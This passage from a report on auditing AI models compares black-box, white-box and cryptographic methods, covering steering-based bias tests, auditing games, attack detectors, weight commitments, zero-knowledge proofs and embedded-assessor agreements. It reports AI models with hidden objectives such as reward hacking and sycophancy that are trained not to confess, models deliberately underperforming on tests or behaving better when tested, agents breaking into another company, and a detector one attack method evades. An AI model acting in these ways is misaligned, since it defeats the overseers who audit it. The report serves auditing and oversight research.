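The second vector comes from a different collection of texts, to check that the result doesn't depend on the first collection. For Llama-3.1, both vectors show a dependence that the black-box test almost missed. For Fin-Llama3, a model adapted to finance, they reverse the direction of the bias. For the other two models, steering and the black-box test give similar results. The sizes are not strictly comparable, because the slope covers one unit of $\lambda$ while the two extremes are two units apart. On tasks about university admissions and medical questions,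 both methods found little bias in most models, so steering does not produce signs of bias everywhere.

The last column checks whether steering reflects anything that could happen in use. Cyberey and colleagues left gender out of the profiles and added first names, which they sorted by how often American parents give them to girls. When they used only names given to one sex, Llama-3.1's bias rose to $-4.26$, close to the steering result. This supports the steering result, but the check is itself a black-box test, so an auditor who thought of varying names could have found the bias with queries alone. The check also depends heavily on the choice of names. Adding names that are at least 90% male or female reduced the bias to $-1.26$. Names given to only one sex may differ from the others in more than gender, for example in how common they are.

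A second check tested whether steering disturbs anything besides gender. A first-order Sobol' index is the share of the variation in a model's output that one input explains alone. Credit history had an index of 0.33 in Llama-3.1. Steering changed the indices of the five most important variables by at most 0.01, compared with 0.02 for stating the gender and 0.07 for adding names. The indices assume that the variables are independent, which some are not. They cover only what the profile lists, so a steering vector that also carried a difference in writing style could pass the check.

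The results on race are harder to interpret. In a simulated trial, the models had to convict or acquit a defendant from one quoted utterance, in either African American Language or White Mainstream English. Steering towards the Black end raised conviction rates in all four models tested, by 19.7 points per unit in Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts. A second vector raised that model's rate by only 4.6 points. Switching the dialect changed the conviction rate by less than 3 points in every model, and slightly lowered it in three of them. When the prompt stated the defendant's race, all four models convicted Black defendants less often, by 6 to 15 points.

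Cyberey and colleagues take the disagreement between the two black-box tests as evidence that such tests are unreliable. They suggest that the models often associate an utterance with a different group from the one in its label. That may be right, but they checked steering against names only for credit scoring, and in the trial task no black-box result confirms the direction of the steering result for most of the models. An auditor who had only the steering result would tell a court that the model is biased against Black defendants, even though the model in use might convict them less often when told their race. The audit should report all of these measurements.

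### Experiments that compare levels of access

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw and other people try to find it without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues ran a game in 2025 in which the flaw was a concealed objective of reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting errors in how the score is calculated. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams, which had different levels of access, found the objective. According to *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), sparse autoencoders could recover the objective, but asking the model directly never worked. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from differences in skill. *AuditBench* also cites a later game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed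 on tests.

A human team can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

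| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with generated prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with generated prompts | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Fixing the start of the reply, with generated prompts | Black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without generated prompts | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
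| Summaries and transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The three best tools needed no access to the model's internals. Each had a second language model write many varied prompts and gave the agent all the answers at once. But these tools require control over the format of the model's input, which a chat API may not allow.

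The white-box tools were sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. They helped most on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered the average by 3.5 to 3.8 points. The hardest models to audit had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. On these, no tool, white-box or black-box, improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

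How much the tools helped depended on the model. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, 8 with sparse autoencoders, 14 with activation oracles, and 15 with each of two black-box tools. For models that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, none of the white-box tools helped. When the agent had the model write the user's messages, some of these users said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the favouritism in 15 runs on one version of the model and 14 on another.

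Extra access can hurt an auditor only if the auditor uses it badly, and this agent followed false leads from the steered replies and sometimes failed to use good evidence. In a model that cheated on programming tests, for example, the autoencoder found features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent went on asking general questions about puzzles and code. The results therefore reflect this agent as much as the tools, and a more capable agent might make better use of the internals. The results also depend on how the behaviours were planted. The tool for continuing plain text succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, perhaps because the models could reproduce something like those documents, which would not exist for a flaw that arose by accident in ordinary training.

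In *MECHAUDIT-40*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied the traces that attacks leave inside a model. They ran 40 published attack methods, in eight categories, on five open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters. In 100,000 pairs of runs, they compared the activations for an attacked prompt with those for a clean version of the same task. They then left out one attack method at a time and tried to identify its category from the other 39. Using the activations, they identified the right category for 82.5% of the methods. Using the models' behaviour, meaning how often each attack succeeded and how often the model refused, they identified it for 85.0%, which is one more method out of 40. Combining the two also gave 85.0%, so the activations did not improve on what an outsider could observe for identifying attack categories.

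A model's internals were more useful for raising an alarm during a single run. Guo and colleagues' detector, which reads activations, caught 81.1% of runs that used an attack method missing from its training, with false alarms on 0.7% of harmless runs. It caught at least half of the runs for each of the 40 methods. A detector that read only the text caught 92.7% overall but none of the runs that used one particular method, which an attacker could choose. A simpler classifier that read activations from every layer had a similar weakness, catching 90.7% overall but 0.5% for its worst method, so internal access alone did not remove it.

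When attacks are rare, most alarms are false even at a false alarm rate of 0.7%. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, a million requests would produce about 81 correct alarms and 7,000 false ones. The detector also needs calibration for each model, and Guo and colleagues did not test it against attackers who know about it and try to evade it.

An auditor using only queries did very well in a blinded test reported in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026). Liu and Yang trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial to predict death or disability, and made 24 copies with one planted flaw each. Some copies underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had a sudden jump in predicted risk at an arbitrary value of a measurement such as blood pressure. GPT-6 Astra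 audited every model three times through a tool that returned only predictions. Liu and Yang fixed the rules for judging its reports before the first run.

The language model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The three runs on each audited model always agreed, so they amount to 24 results, and the 95% interval runs from 80% to 99%. The flaw it missed was the smallest of the reversals. It also reported many other problems, and 60% of the 1,089 reports that a program could check failed the check. Most of those described real features of the audited model that were too small to count, but 15% of the 1,089 described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model. A purpose-built script found all 24 flaws, though the people who wrote it knew which kinds to look for. The language model's prompt also named the three kinds of problem, so the test doesn't show how well it would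 find a flaw of an unexpected kind.

In a secondary test, Liu and Yang asked the auditor to write a simpler formula that reproduced the predictions of each of two neural networks. Its formulas explained almost the same share of the variation with the networks' weights (95.1%) as without them (94.7%). But neither network had a planted flaw, so the comparison doesn't show whether weights help an auditor find one.

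Lamerton and Roger, by contrast, found that black-box audits mostly missed a narrowly trained hidden loyalty in a language model. The range of possible inputs probably explains the difference. The clinical models take 25 named variables, and an auditor can vary each in turn. One planted flaw changed the predictions for only 1% of patients, and GPT-6 Astra still found it in all three runs. A language model accepts any text, so a behaviour that depends on a rare kind of conversation may never come up during an audit. Internal access seems most valuable in such cases, but AuditBench gives little reason to think current tools would reliably find the behaviour.

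### From internal evidence to a claim of safety

A probe can score well by detecting something that is only correlated with the property of interest. Guo and colleagues tried to predict from activations whether an attack had succeeded. With all runs pooled, the predictions scored 0.656 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some attacks succeed more often on some models, and the classifier had learned to recognize those combinations. When they weighted every combination equally and kept related runs out of the training data, the score fell to 0.512. To catch 95% of the successful attacks, the classifier would have had to flag about 90% of the failed ones as well. An auditor relying on the pooled result would have wrongly reported that the activations show whether an attack succeeded.

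An accurate probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. In the sycophancy example, a capable model will almost certainly represent a user's stated politics, whether or not it panders to them, because they are in the prompt. The reassuring result that Casper and colleagues describe will therefore be rare. When a probe fails, the result applies only to that kind of classifier, at that layer, on the conversations tested. A more flexible classifier might still find the information.

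Steering tests whether the model uses the information, but it can push the activations into a state that no prompt would produce. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered models towards honesty, the models often produced false confessions of misalignment. Cyberey and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping $\lambda$ within the range they measured on other sentences. But those sentences were full of gender stereotypes, and a loan application may never carry so strong a signal. Their method also assumes that a concept corresponds to a single direction in the activations, which is not true of every concept. An auditor can test a steering result by looking for an ordinary input with the same effect, as Cyberey and colleagues did with first names. With such an input, the finding would no longer depend on steering.

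An explanation that covers nearly all of a model's behaviour can still miss its failures. The hidden model in the section on surrogates has one extra neuron. An auditor who understood everything except that neuron could reproduce the model's margin exactly on 98.6% of the square, and every failure would lie in the remaining 1.4%. An explanation can also be accurate on average but badly wrong in a few cases. The formulas in Liu and Yang's query-only audits explained 97.6% of the variation in the models' predicted risk, measured in log-odds. If the log-odds have a standard deviation of 1, a formula with that accuracy could be exact for 99 patients in 100 and wrong by 1.5 for the other one, which is the difference between a risk of 20% and a risk of 53%.

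The same arithmetic applies to a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs most of a language model's activations. Its average error can be small even if its error is large on a few prompts, and a deliberately hidden behaviour would need only a few. To rule out such a behaviour, the auditor would need to compute an upper limit on the error for every prompt, which is the same problem that verifiers cannot yet solve for models of this size.

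## Giving auditors internal access without releasing the weights

Methods that use a model's internals must run on a computer that holds the weights, but that computer can belong to the developer. An auditor can send computations to it, write tests for the developer's staff to run, or work on the developer's premises.

| Arrangement | Methods it allows | What could leak | What the auditor takes on trust |
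|---|---|---|---|
| Research API | Gradient-based attacks, probes, steering, fine-tuning; bound propagation if the API runs the auditor's code | Weights, a little at a time | That the API uses the deployed model |
| Tests written on a mock model | Anything the auditor can script in advance | Weights hidden in a test's output | That staff ran the test unchanged on the deployed model |
| Secure room | Any method, in the time allowed | Whatever the auditor remembers or smuggles out | That the room's computers hold the deployed model |
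| Verification by the developer, checked by others | Whatever the developer chose to run | Very little | The developer's records and choice of tests |
| Embedded assessors | Whatever the agreement allows, plus interviews and training records | Trade secrets and plans | The developer's choice of staff and material |

### Running tests on hidden weights

A research API returns gradients and activations as well as answers. If it runs any computation the auditor asks for, it gives de facto white-box access. But the results can reveal the weights. In the two-ReLU network at $(1, 0.5)$, the gradient of A's score is $(1, 1)$ and the gradient of B's is $(1, -1)$. These gradients are the first layer's weights, so an auditor can copy them with two requests. Copying a large model would take far more requests, but a developer still has reason to limit their number, or to return only a final result, such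 as a lower bound on the margin, instead of raw gradients.

A mock model has the same structure as the real one but meaningless weights. The auditor writes and debugs a test on it, and the developer then runs the test on the real model. This works well for a verifier, whose steps the auditor can fix in advance, but poorly for interpretability, where each result determines what to look at next and every round has to go through the developer's staff. The developer also sees the tests before running them.

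An auditor can work interactively in a secure room. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies the risk of losing control of them, each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI's staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the company-issued devices they used never left the premises. The researchers were testing a monitoring system, but the same precautions would suit work on weights. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary.

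Time can limit an auditor as much as the rules do. Mother Jones reports that outside researchers had a total of six days on site for a separate investigation of the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

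Developers can also do the analysis themselves and have an outsider review it. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on models automating research, and published an account of its review process. Reviewing a certificate could be more mechanical, because with the checkable proofs that VNN-COMP's organizers hope for, the reviewer would only have to run a small program. That program would still need the weights, or some trustworthy substitute for them.

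### Committing to the weights

If a developer runs a verifier in private and publishes the certificate, outsiders need to know which weights the verifier checked and whether the model serving customers uses the same weights.

A cryptographic commitment ties the developer to one set of weights without revealing them. The simplest kind is a hash, a short string that a standard program computes from the weights file. Changing a single weight changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one. The developer publishes the hash before the audit, and an auditor in a secure room can recompute it from the file that the verifier reads. A Merkle tree hashes the file in pieces and then hashes those hashes together, so the developer can later reveal one piece and prove that it belongs to the committed file.

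The commitment should also cover the code and number format, because rounding can change the answer when the top candidates have nearly equal scores. Filters and routers need separate commitments.

### Quantization and updates

Developers often quantize a model before serving it, storing its weights with fewer digits so that it needs less memory and compute. A certificate for the original weights doesn't automatically cover the quantized ones. As with a surrogate model, it carries over if the two models' margins differ by less than the proven lower bound throughout the perturbation set.

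In the two-ReLU network, suppose quantization changes each first-layer weight by at most 0.05. For $e = 0.3$, the inputs are at most 1.3 and 0.8, so each score changes by at most $0.05 \times 2.1 = 0.105$ and the margin by at most 0.21. The proven lower bound on the margin was 0.4, so the certificate still holds.

For $e = 0.45$ the lower bound was only 0.1, and the certificate may not hold after the same amount of rounding. If the weights become $(0.95, 0.95)$ and $(1.05, -0.95)$, then at the corner $(1.45, 0.05)$ A scores 1.425 and B scores 1.475, so the answer changes from A to B even though the certificate for the original network was correct.

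The simplest remedy is to run the verifier on the quantized weights and commit to those. Any later update changes the hash, even if it has no effect on the certified inputs. Customers who see a new hash therefore know that the certificate needs checking again, but they can't tell from the hash alone whether it still holds.

### Proving that an answer came from the committed weights

A developer could commit to one model and serve another. It can rule this out for a given answer by attaching a proof that the committed weights produced that answer.

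Checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. To check that a matrix $C$ is the product of $A$ and $B$, the checker can pick a random vector $r$ and compare $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. If $C$ is wrong, the two will almost certainly differ. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this comparison takes about 50 million multiplications, while recomputing the product by the standard method takes about 69 billion. Proof systems for neural networks apply related checks to numbers that the prover has committed to but the checker never sees. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim, so it keeps the weights secret.

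Producing the proof takes much longer than verifying it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, a zero-knowledge system from 2024, on Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model. zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of the model. The proof was 183 kilobytes and took 2.4 seconds to verify.

Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (2026) compares them by proving time per parameter per token, in picoseconds (trillionths of a second). The fourth column below scales each rate up to a 1,000-token answer from a 32-billion-parameter model.

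| System | Measured on | Picoseconds per parameter and token | Time for the example | Zero-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-13B | 30.2 | 16 minutes | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.48–0.75 | 15–24 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | A larger mixture-of-experts model | 0.56 | 18 seconds | Yes |

FlashProve's rate counts only the parameters active for a given token, since a mixture-of-experts model uses a fraction of its weights at a time. Part of the improvement over zkLLM comes from faster hardware. Sable reproduces every rounding step exactly, whereas zkLLM approximates some functions, so the two don't prove quite the same thing.

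zkGPT, a system from 2025, proved a run of a smaller model, GPT-2, in 21.8 seconds on a 16-core processor. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each part of a layer separately, which keeps each proof to between 3.2 and 3.7 kilobytes. An older tool, EZKL, produced a single proof of more than 14 megabytes for a layer narrower than GPT-2's and ran out of memory on wider layers.

Zero-knowledge systems need a commitment to the weights that they can use in calculations, and this takes longer to compute than an ordinary hash. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving how a developer trained a model, takes 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters to compute the commitment, or about half an hour for a model with 13 billion. The developer does this once for each version of the weights.

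*Towards Verifiable AI* also proposes a lighter protocol. The developer commits to all the intermediate values of a run, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals only the values and weights along a path through the network. Checking them takes 12 milliseconds. Each proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes, and discloses some of the weights. A single check could also miss a change outside the path.

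None of these proofs shows that an answer is right or that the model is robust. In principle, though, a developer could use the same method to prove that the verifier's calculation was done correctly. Interval bounds consist mostly of matrix multiplications, so proving them should take only a few times as much computation as proving one answer. Customers would then know, without seeing the weights, that the committed model has a positive margin over the whole perturbation set. Branch and bound would be harder to prove because the proof would have to cover every case.

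### Checking a developer's evaluation with few queries

Measuring a model's failure rate or accuracy requires evaluating many answers, which can take a lot of work. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, show how the model's owner can do most of this work without the auditor having to trust the result.

The gap $g$ is the difference between a claim that the auditor should accept and one that the auditor must reject. With $g = 0.01$, for example, the auditor has to distinguish a model that answers 80% of questions correctly from one that answers 79%. The simplest version works like this:

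1. The auditor draws about $1/g^2 = 10{,}000$ questions and sends them to the owner.
2. The owner runs the model on all of them and reports which answers were correct.
3. The auditor checks that the reported average matches the claim.
4. The auditor picks about $1/g = 100$ questions at random, evaluates the model on them independently and rejects the claim if any result differs from the owner's.

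To raise the reported accuracy by one percentage point, the owner must falsify at least 100 of the 10,000 results. Each random check has at least a 1% chance of finding a false one, so 100 checks would miss them all up to 37% of the time, and 300 checks up to 5% of the time. The figures of 10,000 results and 100 checks are order-of-magnitude estimates. A real audit needs more of both, because sampling error takes up part of the one-point gap.

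The paper's own protocols need the same order of evaluations but less communication. Couteau and colleagues prove that every such protocol needs on the order of $1/g^2$ fresh samples when the true rate is well away from 0% and 100%. The saving comes from needing fewer evaluations. If each human judgment costs five dollars, judging 300 answers instead of 10,000 reduces the cost from $50,000 to $1,500.

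When failures are rare, the interactive proof saves the auditor few evaluations. By the binomial bound, an auditor working alone can show that the failure rate is below 1% with about 300 failure-free draws, and the interactive proof would take about as many evaluations.

Disagreement between judges is a bigger problem. If the owner's and auditor's judges disagree on a share $\kappa$ of answers, the usable gap shrinks to $g - 2\kappa$. With $g = 0.01$ and disagreement on 0.3% of answers, the usable gap is 0.004. The owner's evaluations rise from about 10,000 to 62,500, and the auditor's from about 100 to 625. At 0.5% disagreement, there is no usable gap. People judging whether a reply is harmful usually disagree far more often than that, so a gap of 0.01 is realistic only for tests with automatic scoring.

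Auditors don't need to collect 10,000 real questions if a public program generates questions from a random seed. The parties could take the seed from a lottery draw held after the owner has finalized the model. The owner then evaluates the model on all the questions once, and any number of auditors can check the result with about 100 evaluations each. The finding covers only the kinds of questions the program generates.

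The guarantee also assumes that the owner cannot change the model after seeing the questions. A commitment to the weights, published beforehand, would enforce this if the owner also proves that the answers the auditor checks came from those weights. At FlashProve's rate, proofs for 300 answers from the model in the example above would take about an hour and a half, compared with about 50 hours for all 10,000.

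### Pledges of employee-like access

Cryptography can prove that a result came from a particular model, but it can't show an auditor what the developer chose not to test. This is the main argument for embedded assessors, who work inside the company.

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise on 12 September (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Later that month executives of six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

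*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published on 21 September by the AI policy research organization GovAI, proposes that assessors examine how developers monitor their internal AI agents, what those agents may do, and whether the models are aligned with their developers' intentions. It recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least quarterly, and clear procedures for escalating serious concerns.

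Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, wants the same access as an employee, including all relevant data, logs and documentation, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. Apollo argues that outside testers need deeper access, including white-box access, because models increasingly recognize tests and may behave better in them. That is a good reason to examine more than a model's test answers, but internal methods can also fail if the model's activations during tests differ from those in ordinary use.

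Anthropic announced the first such arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. A verifier needs the architecture as well as the weights, so METR appears unable to carry out weight-based certification unless Anthropic's staff run the verifier.

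Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that it defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes these terms. METR has since published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, the later one on 5 November. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, needs approval before it publishes.

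### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's announcement, which promises access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as source code, training data and model checkpoints (versions saved during training).

| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
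| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, checkpoints and training data; two public reports |
| Goodfire | Analyzing model internals to monitor and debug training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, still under discussion | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access; can sample from checkpoints |
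| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are sufficient | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |

Of these four tasks, only Goodfire's centres on model internals. The others rely mostly on querying non-public models and reading records, which Casper and colleagues call black-box and outside-the-box access. That may be the right choice for studying how a company trains and monitors its models, but it doesn't let an auditor compute with the weights.

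UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that, under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI may withhold material because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. Apollo says in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz that it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may also ask for redactions to the evidence behind a conclusion.

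Critics quickly compared these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that the scopes were very narrow, only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, called the promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October, Mother Jones reports.

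OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The critics are right that the agreements fall short of what Altman promised, since employees don't normally need the company's permission to talk to each new colleague. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has not met the pledge, but he still welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily.

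### Trade secrets and independence

Internal access could expose developers' secrets. Apollo Research accepts that inspecting the later stages of training requires access to some of the most sensitive intellectual property in the world, and companies worry that assessors could take it to rivals. Some findings could also help people misuse a model. Assessors are also targets for theft. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for accessing public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

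Auditors worry that if a developer chooses which models, documents and employees they see, an accurate report on those can still give a misleading picture of the company. Readers will find this harder to notice if the developer also controls publication. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, although Anthropic later became more open in negotiations. If assessors can describe redactions and refusals, as METR and Apollo are allowed to, developers can keep their secrets and readers can still see where the evidence is incomplete.

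Money can also compromise an assessor. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies give it model access and usage credits, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture, its first named embedded evaluator, and the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports this arrangement alongside an open letter in which a group of evaluators argue that embedded assessors should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

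### Legal powers of access

The EU AI Act gives a public authority some of the access that private auditors have to negotiate. Under Article 92 of the Act as adopted in 2024, the European Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model if the documents it has obtained are not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating systemic risks. It may request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. The article doesn't mention weights, but "other technical means" seems broad enough to include computations on them. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

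Private auditors can't invoke this power. Companies may sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the Act. The Code calls for independent external evaluations of models with systemic risk but allows exceptions, for example when a company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify what "appropriate" access for evaluators means. An evaluator who wants gradients or activations may therefore still have to persuade the developer that the audit needs them.

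## Comparing the guarantees and writing the finding

Once an auditor knows what access the developer will give, they still have to choose a method and report the result without overstating it. The table compares the five main kinds of evidence.

| Method | Access needed | Object examined | Assumptions | Every input or most | Source of error | Cost | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
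| Weight-based certification | Weights and architecture | The network in the file | The verifier is sound; the deployed network matches the file | Every input in the perturbation set | Bugs, rounding | Seconds to hours per input; small networks only | One failing input in the set |
| Randomized smoothing | Queries | The wrapper | The model stays fixed; its answers are independent | Every input within the radius | Sampling, up to a stated probability | 100 to 100,000 queries per input | A nearby input with a different majority label |
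| Failure-rate estimation | Queries | The system as queried | Independent draws from the stated distribution | Most inputs from the distribution | Sampling, wrong verdicts on answers | About 3,000 queries to show a rate below 0.1% | A larger sample with a higher rate |
| Attack search | Queries, or gradients for stronger attacks | The system attacked | None, if it finds a failure | Only the inputs tried | A weak search | Hundreds of queries or more | For "no failures found", a better attack |
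| Internal evidence | Activations, often weights | The model's computation | The tool measures what its label claims | Neither; it supports or weakens a hypothesis | Mistaking correlation for use | Varies widely | A test on ordinary inputs that contradicts it |

Refuting a smoothing certificate takes more than one odd answer from the wrapper, because a vote over few copies can go wrong by chance.

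Certification can take a long time, even for networks trained to make it easier. Ladner and colleagues report 60,000 attempts on the six specially trained image classifiers mentioned earlier, and about 5% of them reached the 1,000-second limit. Those 5% alone would take almost 35 days on a single machine. With smoothing, Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify each ImageNet image, or about 15 hours for 500 images.

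### Choosing a method

Five questions usually settle the choice:

1. Which claim does the audit need? An attack search can prove that a model fails, a certificate can rule out failures within a set, and sampling can show how often failures occur. Internal evidence can help explain a failure or suggest where to look for one.
2. Which deployed object is the claim about? A certificate for the network alone leaves out any filter or router, whereas sampling can test the whole system.
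3. Do the altered inputs come from chance or from an adversary? A failure rate is enough for chance. An adversary calls for a certificate or, failing that, the strongest attack search the auditor can run.
4. What access does the auditor have? With the weights of a small network, the auditor can run a verifier. With queries alone, the auditor can certify a wrapper, which helps customers only if the company deploys it.
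5. How many queries can the auditor afford? A small budget limits the auditor to a small certified radius or a loose bound on the failure rate.

If a customer wants proof that no small change can fool an unwrapped API model, and the auditor has only queries, no method fits, and the auditor should report that the access was inadequate. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reserves the lowest of its four ratings for this case, separate from the rating for systems that fall short of industry expectations. If inadequate access prevents assessors from rating any part of a system, the whole system gets the lowest rating.

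### What a finding must state

A reader needs the following to interpret a finding:

- **Model and system:** the version or file hash, the number format and hardware, and any filter, router or wrapper.
- **Perturbation set or distribution:** exact limits, or the program or logs that supplied the inputs.
- **Inputs tested:** how many, where they came from, how the auditor chose them and which ones the auditor left out.
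- **Result and confidence:** all the counts, including undecided cases, with the confidence level of any interval.
- **Method:** the tool and its settings, such as the noise level, the time limit or the number of attack steps.
- **Access:** what the auditor could query, read and modify.
- **Who ran the computation:** on whose machines, and what the auditor checked independently.

Existing reporting standards cover some of this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) includes the model version, number of runs and confidence level. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes any criteria for repeating the evaluation later, which matters for models that change often. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds the auditor's reservations and says other auditors with the same access should be able to reproduce the key steps. In practice, reports often omit what access the auditors had to the model. *Audit Cards* (2025) examined 20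 evaluation reports and found that only 7 specified the auditors' resources, such as model access, computing power and time.

Hardware belongs on the list because the result of a sum on a computer can depend on the precision and order of the additions. For example, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used such differences to build networks whose behavior depends on the machine they run on. These networks misled every verifier tested, because the verifiers analyze a network as if its arithmetic were exact. An honest developer's network is unlikely to be built this way, but a certificate does not rule it out unless the verifier also models the deployed hardware and software.

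### Three findings about one classifier

Suppose a company sells SignReader 2.1, an invented classifier that sorts colour photographs of road signs, 32 by 32 pixels in size, into ten classes. An auditor with supervised access to the weights could write:

> This finding covers only the network in SignReader 2.1 (file hash 7c1e…, single precision). The auditor drew 1,000 photographs at random from the company's test set. The network mislabelled 100. For 640 of the other 900, α,β-CROWN proved that no change of up to 2/255 per colour value alters the label. It found counterexamples for 210 and ran out of time on 50, after 1,000 seconds each. Certified accuracy is 64% (95% interval: 61–67%). Company staff ran α,β-CROWN on the company's computers. The auditor checked the file's hash on site.

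The auditor cannot claim that the API is robust on these 640 photographs, because the test did not include the API's filter and hardware. The auditor also cannot count the 50 undecided photographs as failures. The network is both correct and robust on between 64% and 69% of the sample.

With queries alone, the auditor could certify a wrapper:

> The auditor tested SignReader 2.1 behind a smoothing wrapper (Gaussian noise of 0.25, a public denoiser, majority vote), using query access only and running the wrapper on its own computers. On 2 November 2026 it sent the API 1,100 noisy copies of each of 500 photographs drawn at random from the company's test set. For 310 of them, the wrapper's label is correct and the auditor certified that no change with a Euclidean size below 0.5 can alter it. Certified accuracy is therefore 62% (95% interval: 58–66%). For each photograph, the chance of issuing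 a false certificate is at most 0.1%.

The auditor cannot call SignReader itself robust on this evidence. The auditor also cannot use the two percentages to rank the network and the wrapper, because the perturbation sets differ. Changing all 3,072 colour values by 2/255 moves an image a distance of only 0.43, so the wrapper's certificates cover every change that the weight-based finding covers, and many others.

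The auditor could also sample the system as customers use it:

> The auditor tested SignReader 2.1 through its public API, including the filter. It drew 3,000 photographs at random from one customer's camera logs for October 2026, a number fixed in advance. It rotated each photograph by a random angle of up to 3 degrees either way and sent both versions to the API. The label changed for two photographs. With 95% confidence, the label changes in at most 0.21% of such cases. The auditor had query access only and ran the test on its own computers.

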